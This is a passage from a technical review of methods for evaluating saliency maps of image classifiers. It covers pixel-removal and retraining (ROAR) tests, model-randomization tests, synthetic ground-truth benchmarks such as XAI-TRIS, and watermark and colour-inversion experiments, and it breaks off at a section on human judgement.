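Each step covers a fifth of the image, and the first and last values count half. The deletion area for map A is therefore 0.2 × (0.45 + 0.4 + 0.1) = 0.19. Map A does better on both tests. Because the contributions add up here, the insertion area is always 0.9 minus the deletion area. The two tests can disagree if either pixel 2 or pixel 4 is enough for the network. Restoring either pixel would then bring the confidence back at once, but deleting one would change nothing until the other was deleted too.

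Region perturbation removes small squares instead of single pixels. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give the usual summary, the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ over steps k = 1 to L of ( f(x₀) − f(xₖ) )

f(x₀) is the confidence for the intact image, f(xₖ) is the confidence after k removals, and the result is averaged over all images. In the example, map A scores 4.0/6 = 0.67 and map B scores 2.7/6 = 0.45.

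Tomsett and colleagues tested this measure on a small classifier, replacing pixels with either the average colour or random colours. They ranked the saliency methods separately for each image and checked whether the rankings agreed. They concluded that removal scores can be unreliable for individual maps, that details such as the replacement colour affect the results, and that the measures they compared did not capture the same property.

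### Damaged images and retraining

A photograph with thousands of blank pixels is unlike anything the classifier was trained on, so its confidence may fall because the image is strange rather than because important pixels are missing. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) blanked a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images, which cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still in the images.

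Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Draw a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. A better map should leave a lower accuracy.

They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. A deliberately reversed ranking of the features looked good without retraining, because accuracy fell quickly as features were removed. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

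They then ran ROAR on three sets of photographs: Birdsnap (bird species), Food 101 (dishes) and ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy in percent after removing 10% and 90% of the pixels, averaged over five training runs. VarGrad scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies across noisy copies of the image.

| Ranking | Birdsnap, 10% / 90% | Food 101, 10% / 90% | ImageNet, 10% / 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
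| Random | 60.11 / 38.12 | 80.66 / 68.37 | 72.65 / 63.53 |
| Sobel edge filter | 59.73 / 44.33 | 81.17 / 69.58 | 72.89 / 65.94 |
| Gradient | 62.12 / 56.08 | 83.79 / 78.36 | 72.94 / 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 64.79 / 60.30 | 84.01 / 80.87 | 73.17 / 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 58.47 / 59.76 | 80.06 / 75.69 | 72.29 / 70.38 |
| VarGrad | 41.71 / 9.23 | 79.55 / 15.69 | 69.24 / 10.41 |

With 90% of pixels removed, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients both did worse than random scores on all three datasets. Hooker and colleagues write that the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random scores at every level of removal, but in their own figures, guided backpropagation beat both random scores and the edge filter on every dataset at 10% removal.

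Guided backpropagation's poor result at 90% comes partly from how Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels. On Birdsnap, accuracy was higher after they removed 90% of the pixels by guided backpropagation (59.76%) than after 50% (55.47%), probably because they ranked signed scores. A guided map often has strongly negative values right next to strongly positive ones, so the last tenth of the pixels may still trace the bird's outline. When they ranked by squared scores, which ignore the sign, guided backpropagation's result at 90% improved by 8.43%, and all three methods did slightly better than random.

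The arrangement of the removed pixels also matters. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad tends to remove whole objects, while the simpler methods remove pixels spread over the image. Random removal leaves a few pixels in every part of the object, and a retrained network can apparently fill in the rest. The team also ran the reverse experiment, keeping only the highest-scoring 10% of pixels and retraining. Accuracy on ImageNet was 71.03% for guided backpropagation, 70.38% for integrated gradients, 63.60% for random pixels and 53.38% for VarGrad, which almost reverses the ROAR ranking. They considered this version poor at separating methods, but it suggests that a map can lose to random scores in ROAR even if its highest-scoring pixels are useful.

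Retraining also changes what the experiment tests, because the new network is not the one the map explains. It can learn from pixels that the original network ignored. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If a map removes pixels along outlines, the gaps may show the object's shape. Hooker and colleagues argue that a sharp fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels mattered to the original network. If accuracy does not fall, the result is harder to interpret, because other pixels may carry the same information.

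*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) repeated ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs. Integrated gradients again did poorly, guided backpropagation and RectGrad gave similar results, and Grad-CAM did clearly better. Grad-CAM highlights compact areas, so its advantage may have the same cause as VarGrad's.

### The conflict

Binder and colleagues ran both kinds of test on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using the first 1,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. For the removal test, they took the 30 square regions with the highest average scores and replaced them one by one with the same regions from a blurred copy of the image. The squares were 8 or 15 pixels wide, so together they covered at most about 4% or 13% of a 224 by 224 image. They did not retrain the networks, but blurring preserves the colours and does less damage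 than black squares.

In the pixel-removal experiments, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Binder and colleagues plot the results as curves and describe the advantage as substantial. The order reversed when they randomized the networks from the top down. They measured the squared distance between rescaled maps, which is about 2 for two unrelated maps with an average near zero. The distance was close to 2 for the gradient and integrated gradients, but much smaller for guided maps.

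EfficientNet-B0 uses SiLU, so its guided result needs some caution, but the other two networks use ReLUs and show the same conflict.

### Noise lowers similarity

Binder and colleagues argue that the randomization scores are at fault, partly because noise alone can produce a good score. They proved this for structural similarity, rank correlation and squared distance. Among pairs of maps that aren't negatively correlated, uncorrelated pairs score as the most different on these measures.

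Suppose the maps before and after randomization have a correlation of 0.6. If we add independent noise to each map, with the same variance as the map itself, the covariance stays the same but both variances double, so the correlation falls to 0.3. With three times as much noise variance, it falls to 0.15. The method now seems far more sensitive to the model, although we have only added noise.

The same network and image always give the same gradient map. But the gradients of deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, so gradient maps may do well on the randomization test partly because of their noisy texture. Ranking methods by how much their maps change is therefore unreliable. The noise doesn't explain why a guided backpropagation map stays the same when the last layer changes.

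### Lower layers keep their pattern

The other argument is that, in top-down randomization, the layers below the random ones still respond strongly to some parts of the image and weakly to others, and the random weights above them tend to preserve that difference.

Suppose a unit with random weights receives input from two equally large groups of units, one with activations of 10 and the other with activations of 1. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes more is only about 3%. Even with nine times as many weak units as strong ones, the chance is about 9%. Binder and colleagues proved the general formula for a single unit, not for a whole network.

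They also kept a VGG-16's trained weights up to layer 12 and randomized the layers above five times. The LRP maps still marked features such as a hat, the outline of a fish and a golf flag, and left out a lake and grass. A map of the summed activations at layer 12, which uses no class score, showed a related pattern. A faithful map should therefore keep some of this pattern after the randomization.

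Skip connections can make the problem worse. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolution near the top of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores stayed clearly correlated with the originals because much of the signal bypassed the random layer. The LRP map hardly changed either, which was correct. A tester should therefore check how much the output has changed before treating a stable map as a failure.

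This argument explains why the same areas can stay blank, but not why the rest of the map should stay the same. Randomizing the last layer should change which features count for and against the class, yet the guided maps that Sixt and colleagues drew for VGG-16 did not change. Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations. They propose using the similarity score only as a yes-or-no check for an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Guided backpropagation fails even this check for the last layers of VGG-16.

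### Revised randomization tests

Binder and colleagues suggest comparing only the pixels that the lower layers respond to, and leaving out anything that passes through skip connections. They admit that these corrections are hard to define for networks in general. They also suggest that randomizing from the bottom up could be more valid, because it removes the strong activations that otherwise remain.

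*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) ran the randomization test in both directions on a method that hides parts of an image with random masks. The maps lost their structure as soon as one layer was randomized, whether the test started from the first layer or the last. But bottom-up randomization is a weak test of class sensitivity, because randomizing the filters in the first layer also blurs guided backpropagation maps. A method can therefore pass at the first step and still ignore the last layer.

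Hedström and colleagues revised the test in two ways in 2024. Their smooth version averages the maps over several noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of grainy methods. Their efficient version randomizes the whole network at once and compares the complexity of the two maps instead of their similarity. According to *REPEAT* (2024), one motive was the high computing cost of randomizing layer by layer. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the formula as

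score = ( C(random) − C(trained) ) / C(trained)

where C is the entropy of the map's histogram, a measure of how evenly the scores spread over their range. If a trained network's map has 70% of its pixels in one of four brightness ranges and 10% in each of the others, its entropy is 1.36 bits. If a random network's map spreads evenly over all four, its entropy is 2 bits and the score is 0.47. A map that was already noisy before randomization has little room to rise, so noise no longer guarantees a good score.

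However, a histogram doesn't record where in the image the scores lie, so a smooth map can move from one side to the other and still get a score of zero. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied the original, smooth and efficient tests to Grad-CAM on three convolutional networks. All the scores were zero or very small, and the study concludes that these tests are unsuited to Grad-CAM. It also treats a low score as good on all three tests, although by the formula above a low score on the efficient test means the map's complexity hardly rose.

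To test class sensitivity, one can compare the maps for two classes without changing the weights, as Sixt and colleagues did. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* calls this the random logit test. The test doesn't randomize any layers, so the argument about surviving activations doesn't apply. If the comparison uses structural similarity, noise can still improve the score.

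### Edges or early layers?

There are two likely reasons why guided backpropagation does well when Binder and colleagues remove pixels. Removing edges may hurt any classifier, so a map that highlights edges could do well without depending on the model. Alternatively, the guided map may contain information about which parts of the image the early layers respond to.

Replacing squares with a blurred version favours maps that highlight edges. Blurring a patch of clear sky leaves it almost unchanged, so it can hardly lower the classifier's confidence. If a map ranks detailed areas first, none of its 30 squares fall on sky. The gradient may also score worse because its positive and negative speckles partly cancel when averaged over a square.

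An edge filter shows how well a map can score without using the model. In the insertion test of Kapishnikov and colleagues, a map of edges beat the gradient. Binder and colleagues removed about 10% of the image, so their results can be compared with ROAR's at 10%. There, guided backpropagation did best on all three datasets, followed by the Sobel filter, the gradient and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation therefore still ranks above the two gradient methods after retraining, at least when few pixels are removed.

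On Birdsnap, guided backpropagation beat the gradient by 3.65 points, and the Sobel filter alone beat it by 2.39. On Food 101, the margins were 3.73 and 2.62 points. The Sobel filter does not use the network, yet it achieved about two thirds of guided backpropagation's advantage on these two datasets. On ImageNet, it achieved almost none of that advantage (0.05 of 0.65 points).

The experiment that kept only the top 10% of pixels supports the early-layer explanation more strongly. On Birdsnap, retrained networks reached 62.59% accuracy with the pixels selected by guided backpropagation and 44.81% with those selected by the Sobel filter. On ImageNet, the figures were 71.03% and 65.79%. Both methods mark edges, but guided backpropagation seems to choose more useful ones. This agrees with Nie and colleagues' finding that trained convolutional layers remove parts of the background from the guided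 map.

Neither explanation requires the map to depend on the last layers. A removal test usually measures the model's confidence in one class, and many photographs contain one main object. Removing the object's outlines lowers that confidence whether or not the map differs between "tabby" and "Persian cat". Guided backpropagation can therefore do well at identifying pixels that matter without explaining why the model chose one class over another.

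### Tests on transformers

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) check more directly how much removal tests depend on class information. They studied a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. For several saliency methods, they made a second version that averages the maps over all three classes. They removed patches by masking them in the attention calculation, so the network never received them.

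Without class information, Grad-CAM's deletion area worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, though it was still better than the 0.512 for a random order. The area for Grad-SAM, which combines attention with gradients, improved slightly, from 0.412 to 0.403. So a map that cannot distinguish classes can do well in a deletion test. The averaged versions, which lacked class information, also used absolute gradients, so class information was not the only difference.

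The choice of replacement also had a large effect. The table shows the deletion areas (lower is better) for the ordinary, class-specific maps. Gradient Attention Rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers with gradients of the class score. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.

| Order of removal | Black patches | White patches | Attention masking |
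|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The methods are clearly better than a random order with attention masking but hardly differ from it with black patches, probably because any black patch disturbs the network. The classifier was right for only 57% of the test scans, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models.

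*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) describes a method that did well in pixel-removal tests but whose map seemed not to change when the model's weights were randomized. Angelakis trained small transformers on seven sets of medical images and tested the explanations with 1,200 maps per method. The randomization test used 28 images and replaced all the weights.

| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Cosine after randomization | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
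|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.279 | 0.423 | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.310 | 0.388 | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.341 | 0.364 | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |

Gradient Attention Rollout was the best of these methods on both removal tests, but by cosine similarity its maps were the same for trained and random networks. The other two measures showed little similarity. The rank correlation between the maps was slightly negative, and their most important patches overlapped by 14%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

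The cosine is misleading here because the maps are positive and nearly uniform. The maps (1.00, 1.01, 1.02) and (1.02, 1.01, 1.00) have a cosine of 0.9999, although they rank the patches in opposite orders. A deletion test uses only the order, so it can detect these tiny differences. This apparent conflict between removal and randomization therefore comes from the similarity measure. The measure does not explain the conflict over guided backpropagation, because guided backpropagation's maps also keep their pattern when the class changes.

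Nishankar and colleagues found that faithfulness correlation, another common test, hardly separated the methods in their benchmark. The test changes random groups of pixels and correlates each group's total saliency score with the change in the network's output. They used 20 groups of 224 pixels per image, each covering less than half a percent of a 224 by 224 image, and they limit their conclusion to these settings. In their localization test, the methods' rankings on different networks had an average correlation of 0.35, and only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with linear attention. A result for guided backpropagation on ResNet-50 is therefore weak evidence about maps for newer networks.

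### High removal scores by another route

A map can also do well on removal because the damaged image activates features that had little to do with the original prediction. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, demonstrated this by optimizing maps directly for the insertion test. For each image, they first switched off channels near the end of the network, always choosing the one that lowered the confidence most, until the confidence had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off and calculated

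ρ = insertion area with the channels off / insertion area with the channels on

ρ should be low if a map restores the pixels that led to the original prediction, because the network has lost the channels it used to make that prediction. The optimized maps had the highest insertion scores of any method on VGG16 and ResNet50, but they kept about four fifths of those scores (ρ of about 0.79 to 0.82) without the channels that had mattered most for the intact image. The optimization could even make the network predict the chosen class from an entirely black starting image.

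Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, also changes the backward pass. During the search for the best map, it sets a gradient to zero wherever following it would move a unit further from its activation on the intact image. This made the insertion score depend on the original channels again. Unlike guided backpropagation, ClipGrad blocks gradients based on a comparison with the network's original activations, and it can let both positive and negative gradients through.

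## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Nobody knows exactly which pixels of a photograph an ImageNet classifier relies on, so randomization and pixel-removal tests check saliency maps indirectly. Several groups have built images where they control which pixels can reveal the class. They train a classifier on these images, draw maps of its decisions, and measure how much of each map falls on the informative pixels. They also score edge filters the same way to see how well a map can do without the classifier.

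This design works only if the classifier uses the pixels the experimenters planted. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) points out that a model may reach a given accuracy with one feature alone, so the data must force it to use the planted one. For example, if the background in photographs of dogs and birds always matches the label, the classifier may use the background, the animal or both, and a map that marks either could be right.

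### T and L shapes on a noisy background

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, generated grey images of 64 by 64 pixels containing T-shaped and L-shaped figures, like the pieces in Tetris. In most of their tasks, each image is a weighted sum:

image = α · shape + (1 − α) · background

A larger α makes the shape stand out more. There are four tasks, each with two classes.

| Task | What the image contains | What determines the class |
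|---|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right | Which shape is present |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, which scale the background instead of adding to it | Which shape is present |
| Rigid | A T or an L in any position, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees | Which shape is present |
| XOR | Both shapes in fixed positions, each added to or subtracted from the background | Whether both shapes have the same sign |

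The background is independent noise at every pixel, the same kind of noise heavily blurred, or a greyscale ImageNet photograph. Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each combination of task and background. They trained a fully connected network and a small convolutional network on every task, and a linear classifier on the linear task. They chose α so that average accuracy reached at least 80%. They compared sixteen saliency methods with four baselines that ignore the model: a Sobel filter, a Laplace filter, random numbers and the image itself.

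One of their measures is the share of the map's total weight that falls on the informative pixels. Another is a score based on the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the map's weight must move to be spread evenly over those pixels. The score is found by dividing this distance by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from 1. In the following example, a shape covers pixels 2 to 4 in a row of five.

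| Map | Share of weight on the shape | Earth mover's score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.83 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.67 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |

The second map misses the shape completely but still gets 0.67 because its weight is right next to the shape. In a 64 by 64 image, the largest distance is about 89 pixels, so shifting a whole map by one pixel changes the score by only about 0.01. The earth mover's score therefore penalizes edge filters only slightly for marking pixels just outside an object, which they often do.

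With blurred backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly all of the sixteen saliency methods in the rigid and XOR tasks. In the rigid task, it scored best for the fully connected network and nearly best for the convolutional one. It must therefore have beaten guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, two of the sixteen, for the fully connected network, although Clark and colleagues show those two methods' scores only as box plots in an appendix. No saliency method was best in every task.

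The blurring explains much of the filter's success. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and every pixel is independent, the Laplace filter's output has a standard deviation of about 4.5, which would hide a faint shape. For noise with the same standard deviation that has been blurred as in the benchmark, the output's standard deviation is only about 0.014, so almost all that remains is the outline of the shape.

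Clark and colleagues advise caution about the results of the rigid task. With a blurred background, they set α to 0.375 in this task, compared with 0.02 in the linear task, so the shapes were much more conspicuous than objects in most photographs. This helps an edge filter, and maps of the convolutional network also did well in this task. The filter's better performance shows that many saliency methods put weight away from the shape, but that weight may be correct, because the classifier may have been using the background.

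### Pixels that help without being informative

Most saliency methods did worse on blurred backgrounds than on independent noise. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressors, which are features that carry no information about the label by themselves but help a model cancel noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a minimal example. The label z is 1 or −1, and a disturbance η is added to it:

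x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η

The second feature is independent of the label, but the model f = x₁ − x₂ uses it to recover the label perfectly, while x₁ alone gives only a noisy estimate. If z = 1 and η = 0.7, the features are 1.7 and 0.7, and their difference is 1. Blurred noise can be subtracted in a similar way. With the blur used in XAI-TRIS, the noise correlation is about 0.998 between neighbouring pixels and still about 0.78 between pixels ten apart, so a classifier can estimate the noise under a shape from the pixels beside it.

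The gradient map of f is (1, −1), so x₂ appears as important as x₁. Wilming and colleagues proved that many other methods also give suppressors nonzero scores. Suppressors also appear important in pixel-removal tests, because setting x₂ to zero changes the prediction to z + η and increases the error. A map can therefore do well on a removal test by marking a suppressor.

Wilming and colleagues hold that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) defend this requirement by considering why people want explanations. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A good model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A researcher who sees a high score for age might wrongly conclude that age predicts the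 disease. In photographs, lighting and weather can play the same role as age.

But the model in this example does use age. Similarly, (1, −1) is the faithful map of f = x₁ − x₂, and a map of (1, 0) would describe a different model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) considered a related choice for Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features. They concluded that the right choice depends on the application, using credit risk and biological discovery as examples.

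Haufe and colleagues question what it means for a model to use a feature. In one of their examples, x₁ = y − x₂, where y is the target, so the best model adds the two features. Suppose y = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, so x₁ = 0.5. If x₂ rises to 0.8 in the real world, x₁ falls to 0.2 and the output stays at 1. Judged by this change, the model does not use x₂. But if someone edits only x₂ in the data, the output rises to 1.3. The gradient describes the effect of the edit, and both descriptions of the model are correct.

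Requiring important features to be associated with the label also causes a problem in the XOR task. In both classes, each shape is added to the background in half of the images and subtracted in the other half, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Under a strict test of single features, both shapes would count as unimportant. XAI-TRIS avoids this by also accepting features that determine the label by construction. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) explains that suppressors are hard to separate from such features by a statistical test alone, because they too become informative once other features are known. It also says that the effect of suppressors on explanations is hard to estimate in practice.

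Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested whether suppressors cause the drop on blurred backgrounds. They applied five whitening techniques, which reduce or remove the correlations between pixels, to an 8 by 8 version of the benchmark and trained new classifiers on the results. Three of the techniques raised the average scores almost to the level for independent noise, although the gains differed between saliency methods and models.

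This fits the suppressor explanation, but the experiment doesn't closely match the theory. Clark and colleagues calculated that, with two features, only partial regression removes the weight from the suppressor. This technique replaces each feature with the part that the others can't predict. On the images, however, it was one of the two least effective techniques. They point out that the two-feature result doesn't extend to more features. Whitening also changes the images and the classifiers, so suppressors may not be the only reason for the improvement.

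### Guided backpropagation and edge filters on brain scans

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, compared guided backpropagation with both edge filters. Their method, PatternLocal, approximates the classifier by a linear model around one image. It then replaces each weight with a measure of how strongly that feature varies with the linear model's output in similar training images, so the map depends on the data as well as the model. In the two-feature example, the weights are (1, −1) and the output equals z. Since z varies with x₁ but not with x₂, the new map is (1, 0).

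On XAI-TRIS, the filters were competitive only in the rigid task with a blurred background. There they did at least as well as PatternLocal, which clearly beat the other saliency methods, including guided backpropagation. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute the filters' success to the sharp lines of the shapes.

They also used 7,500 slices of real brain scans with three to five artificial lesions each. A convolutional network had to tell whether the lesions were compact or irregular. The table shows errors, so lower numbers are better. The last column counts only regions or pixels with a score above 0.9, where the maximum is 1.

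| Method | Earth mover's distance | Share of weight off the lesions | Share off the lesions, top scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.803 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.804 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.538 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.827 |

Guided backpropagation beat both filters, though only by a small margin when all scores are counted. The lesions have soft edges, so the filters respond most strongly to the anatomy instead. An edge filter can therefore do better or worse than guided backpropagation, depending on whether the object of interest has the sharpest outline in the image.

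Guided backpropagation and the gradient scored nearly the same, which is surprising because the two methods usually produce very different pictures. The software may be the reason, since Captum's version of guided backpropagation skips ReLUs written as function calls. Until someone has checked the code, these scores are weak evidence about guided backpropagation itself.

Integrated gradients may have scored higher partly because of the black area around the brain. The method multiplies by each pixel's difference from a baseline, so with a black baseline, black pixels score zero. DeepLIFT and gradient SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients that averages over several baselines or noisy inputs, also multiply by this difference, and they scored almost the same as integrated gradients.

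PatternLocal did worst in the table when all its regions counted, and had the lowest earth mover's distance (0.102) only when the comparison was limited to the top scores. Gjølbye and colleagues had tuned its settings on validation images to match the known answer as closely as possible, whereas guided backpropagation and the filters had no settings to tune. Someone explaining a real classifier could not tune PatternLocal this way, because they would not know the right answer.

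### A watermark with three different roles

In a well-known case, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the researchers concluded that the classifier had learned to use it as a shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether LRP would have highlighted the watermark anyway. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset:

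- *Confounded*: a pale, translucent watermark covers part of 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so it helps to predict the class.
- *Balanced*: the watermark appears in half of the images of each class and says nothing about the class by itself.
- *No watermark*: the photographs are unchanged.

For each version, they trained convolutional networks from five random starting points on each of five splits of the data. The confounded networks did use the watermark. Their AUROC, the chance that a network ranks a random dog image as more dog-like than a random cat image, was 0.92 on confounded test images but 0.79 on balanced ones. Networks trained on balanced data had an AUROC of about 0.89 on all three kinds of test images.

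Clark and colleagues then drew maps of every test image with and without the watermark. They measured relative importance, the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels divided by the average for the whole image. A value of 1 means that the watermark's pixels score no higher or lower than the image's average. The watermark covers about 12% of the image, so a value of 2 means that it has about 24% of the map's total absolute score. The table shows the averages for dog images. The last column gives the range over the three kinds of network.

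| Method | Watermark present: confounded network | Watermark present: balanced network | Watermark present: network that never saw it | Watermark absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeconvNet | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.01–1.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 1.04–1.20 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 | 1.04–1.19 |
| LRP, basic rule with ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 | 1.06–1.21 |
| LRP, αβ rule | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 | 0.97–1.15 |
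| Laplace filter | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.05 |
| Image itself | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.98 |

All five methods highlighted the watermark for every kind of network. Across the three kinds, the watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% (DeconvNet) to 67% (LRP with ε) of the variance in relative importance. In a comparison of the confounded and balanced networks, the training data explained only 2 to 3%. Someone using one of these maps to look for shortcuts could not tell whether the watermark was one.

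However, the figure of 2 to 3% understates the influence of training, because it pools test images with and without the watermark, and the training data presumably matter mainly when the watermark is present. Subtracting each image's score without the watermark from its score with it gives the importance the watermark adds. For dog images and the αβ rule, this difference was 43% higher in the confounded networks (0.93) than in the balanced ones (0.65). It was 15% higher for integrated gradients and 60% higher for DeconvNet, though only 18% higher for DeconvNet on cat images. The maps do reflect what the networks learned about the watermark, but a user would need a comparison network to notice.

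When the networks that never saw a watermark are included, the training data explain 8 to 31% of the variance, with the highest share for DeconvNet. The networks that never saw a watermark gave it the most weight, which may be correct. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean photographs to 0.87 on balanced test images, so the unfamiliar logo did affect their predictions. The balanced networks may also use the watermark's pixels, for example to subtract the logo from the animal underneath.

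Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend mostly on conspicuous features of the test image and are largely independent of the model. Their results don't fully support the second claim, because a faithful map could also highlight the watermark in all three cases. They had two versions of every test image, so they could have measured how much the watermark changed each network's class score and compared that change with the map. This would have shown how much of the highlighting was justified.

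Their measure also ignores signs. In the confounded networks, the watermark should count as evidence for "dog", while in the balanced networks its positive and negative effects may cancel. Suppose three watermark pixels score (2, 2, 1) in one network and (2, −2, 1) in another. The average absolute score is 1.67 in both, but the sums are 5 and 1. For integrated gradients, such a sum estimates how much the region contributes to the class score relative to the baseline. In the randomization tests, signs changed more than any other feature of these maps, so an unsigned measure may miss the part that depends most on the model.

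### Inverting the colours

The watermark is bright and has sharp edges, and either property could produce a high score. To separate the two effects, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour codes, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The photographs contain the same information, and the networks performed about as well as before. The edges are also equally strong, so the absolute output of the Laplace filter stays the same, but the watermark's pixels now have small values instead of large ones.

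We can see what to expect from a linear model with two inputs, a watermark pixel with brightness 0.9 and a fur pixel with brightness 0.3. The first model, f = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, outputs 0.6. When the image is inverted, a second model, f = 1 − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, gives the same output.

| | Watermark | Fur |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 0.45 | 0.15 |
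| Inverted code | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Gradient | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gradient times input | −0.05 | −0.35 |

Inversion doesn't change the size of the gradient, but it moves the product of gradient and input from the watermark to the fur. It should therefore reverse the result for methods that multiply by the input and not change it for methods that respond to edges.

The five methods divided roughly along these lines. Adding the watermark still raised its relative importance with DeconvNet and the αβ rule, as it did with the Laplace filter, but now lowered it with gradient SHAP and LRP with ε. With integrated gradients, the watermark's relative importance also fell for the confounded and balanced networks, but didn't visibly shift for the networks that had never seen a watermark. In a ReLU network, the basic LRP rule is essentially gradient times input, so LRP's reversal fits the calculation. DeconvNet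 changes the backward rule and never multiplies by the image, so the watermark's brightness can't directly cause its high score.

The reversal doesn't prove that integrated gradients or gradient SHAP are wrong. They measure contributions relative to a baseline of zeros, which is a black image in the ordinary colour encoding and a white one after inversion. A pale watermark differs a lot from black but only a little from white, so each map can be correct for its own baseline. But few users would expect the colour encoding to determine whether a map reveals the watermark.

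The αβ rule is harder to classify because, like the basic rule, it uses the pixel values in the first layer. It followed the edges in this experiment but brightness in a second study by the same team. For that study, Clark and colleagues used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and stored each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal images and brightened half of the vehicle images. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter.

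Networks trained on the confounded images clearly relied on lightness, since their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced images. Yet integrated gradients, gradient SHAP and both versions of LRP gave the lightness channel more weight in brightened images and less in darkened ones, whatever the network had learned. The exception was DeconvNet, whose scores hardly changed with lightness for the other networks but rose slightly in both darkened and brightened images for those trained on confounded images. This is the desired pattern, because both darkening and brightening were clues to the class.

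Neither study includes the plain gradient or guided backpropagation. Without the plain gradient, we can't tell whether DeconvNet follows edges because of its backward ReLU or because the network's true gradient is also large there. DeconvNet is a reasonable substitute for guided backpropagation in these networks because their max-pooling makes the two methods behave more alike. The networks were trained from scratch and are small, with three convolutional layers and, in the XAI-TRIS convolutional network, at most 32 filters per layer. More filters help guided backpropagation redraw an image, at least in random networks, so a larger network could give a different result.

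## Sharpened maps in practice: medical images, debugging and human judgement

In the watermark experiments, a user could have told the networks apart only by comparing their maps, but people who check a model usually have just one network and a handful of heatmaps. Two controlled studies tested people in this situation, and in both, many participants failed to reject a classifier that relied on the wrong part of the image.

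### Can people spot a faulty model?

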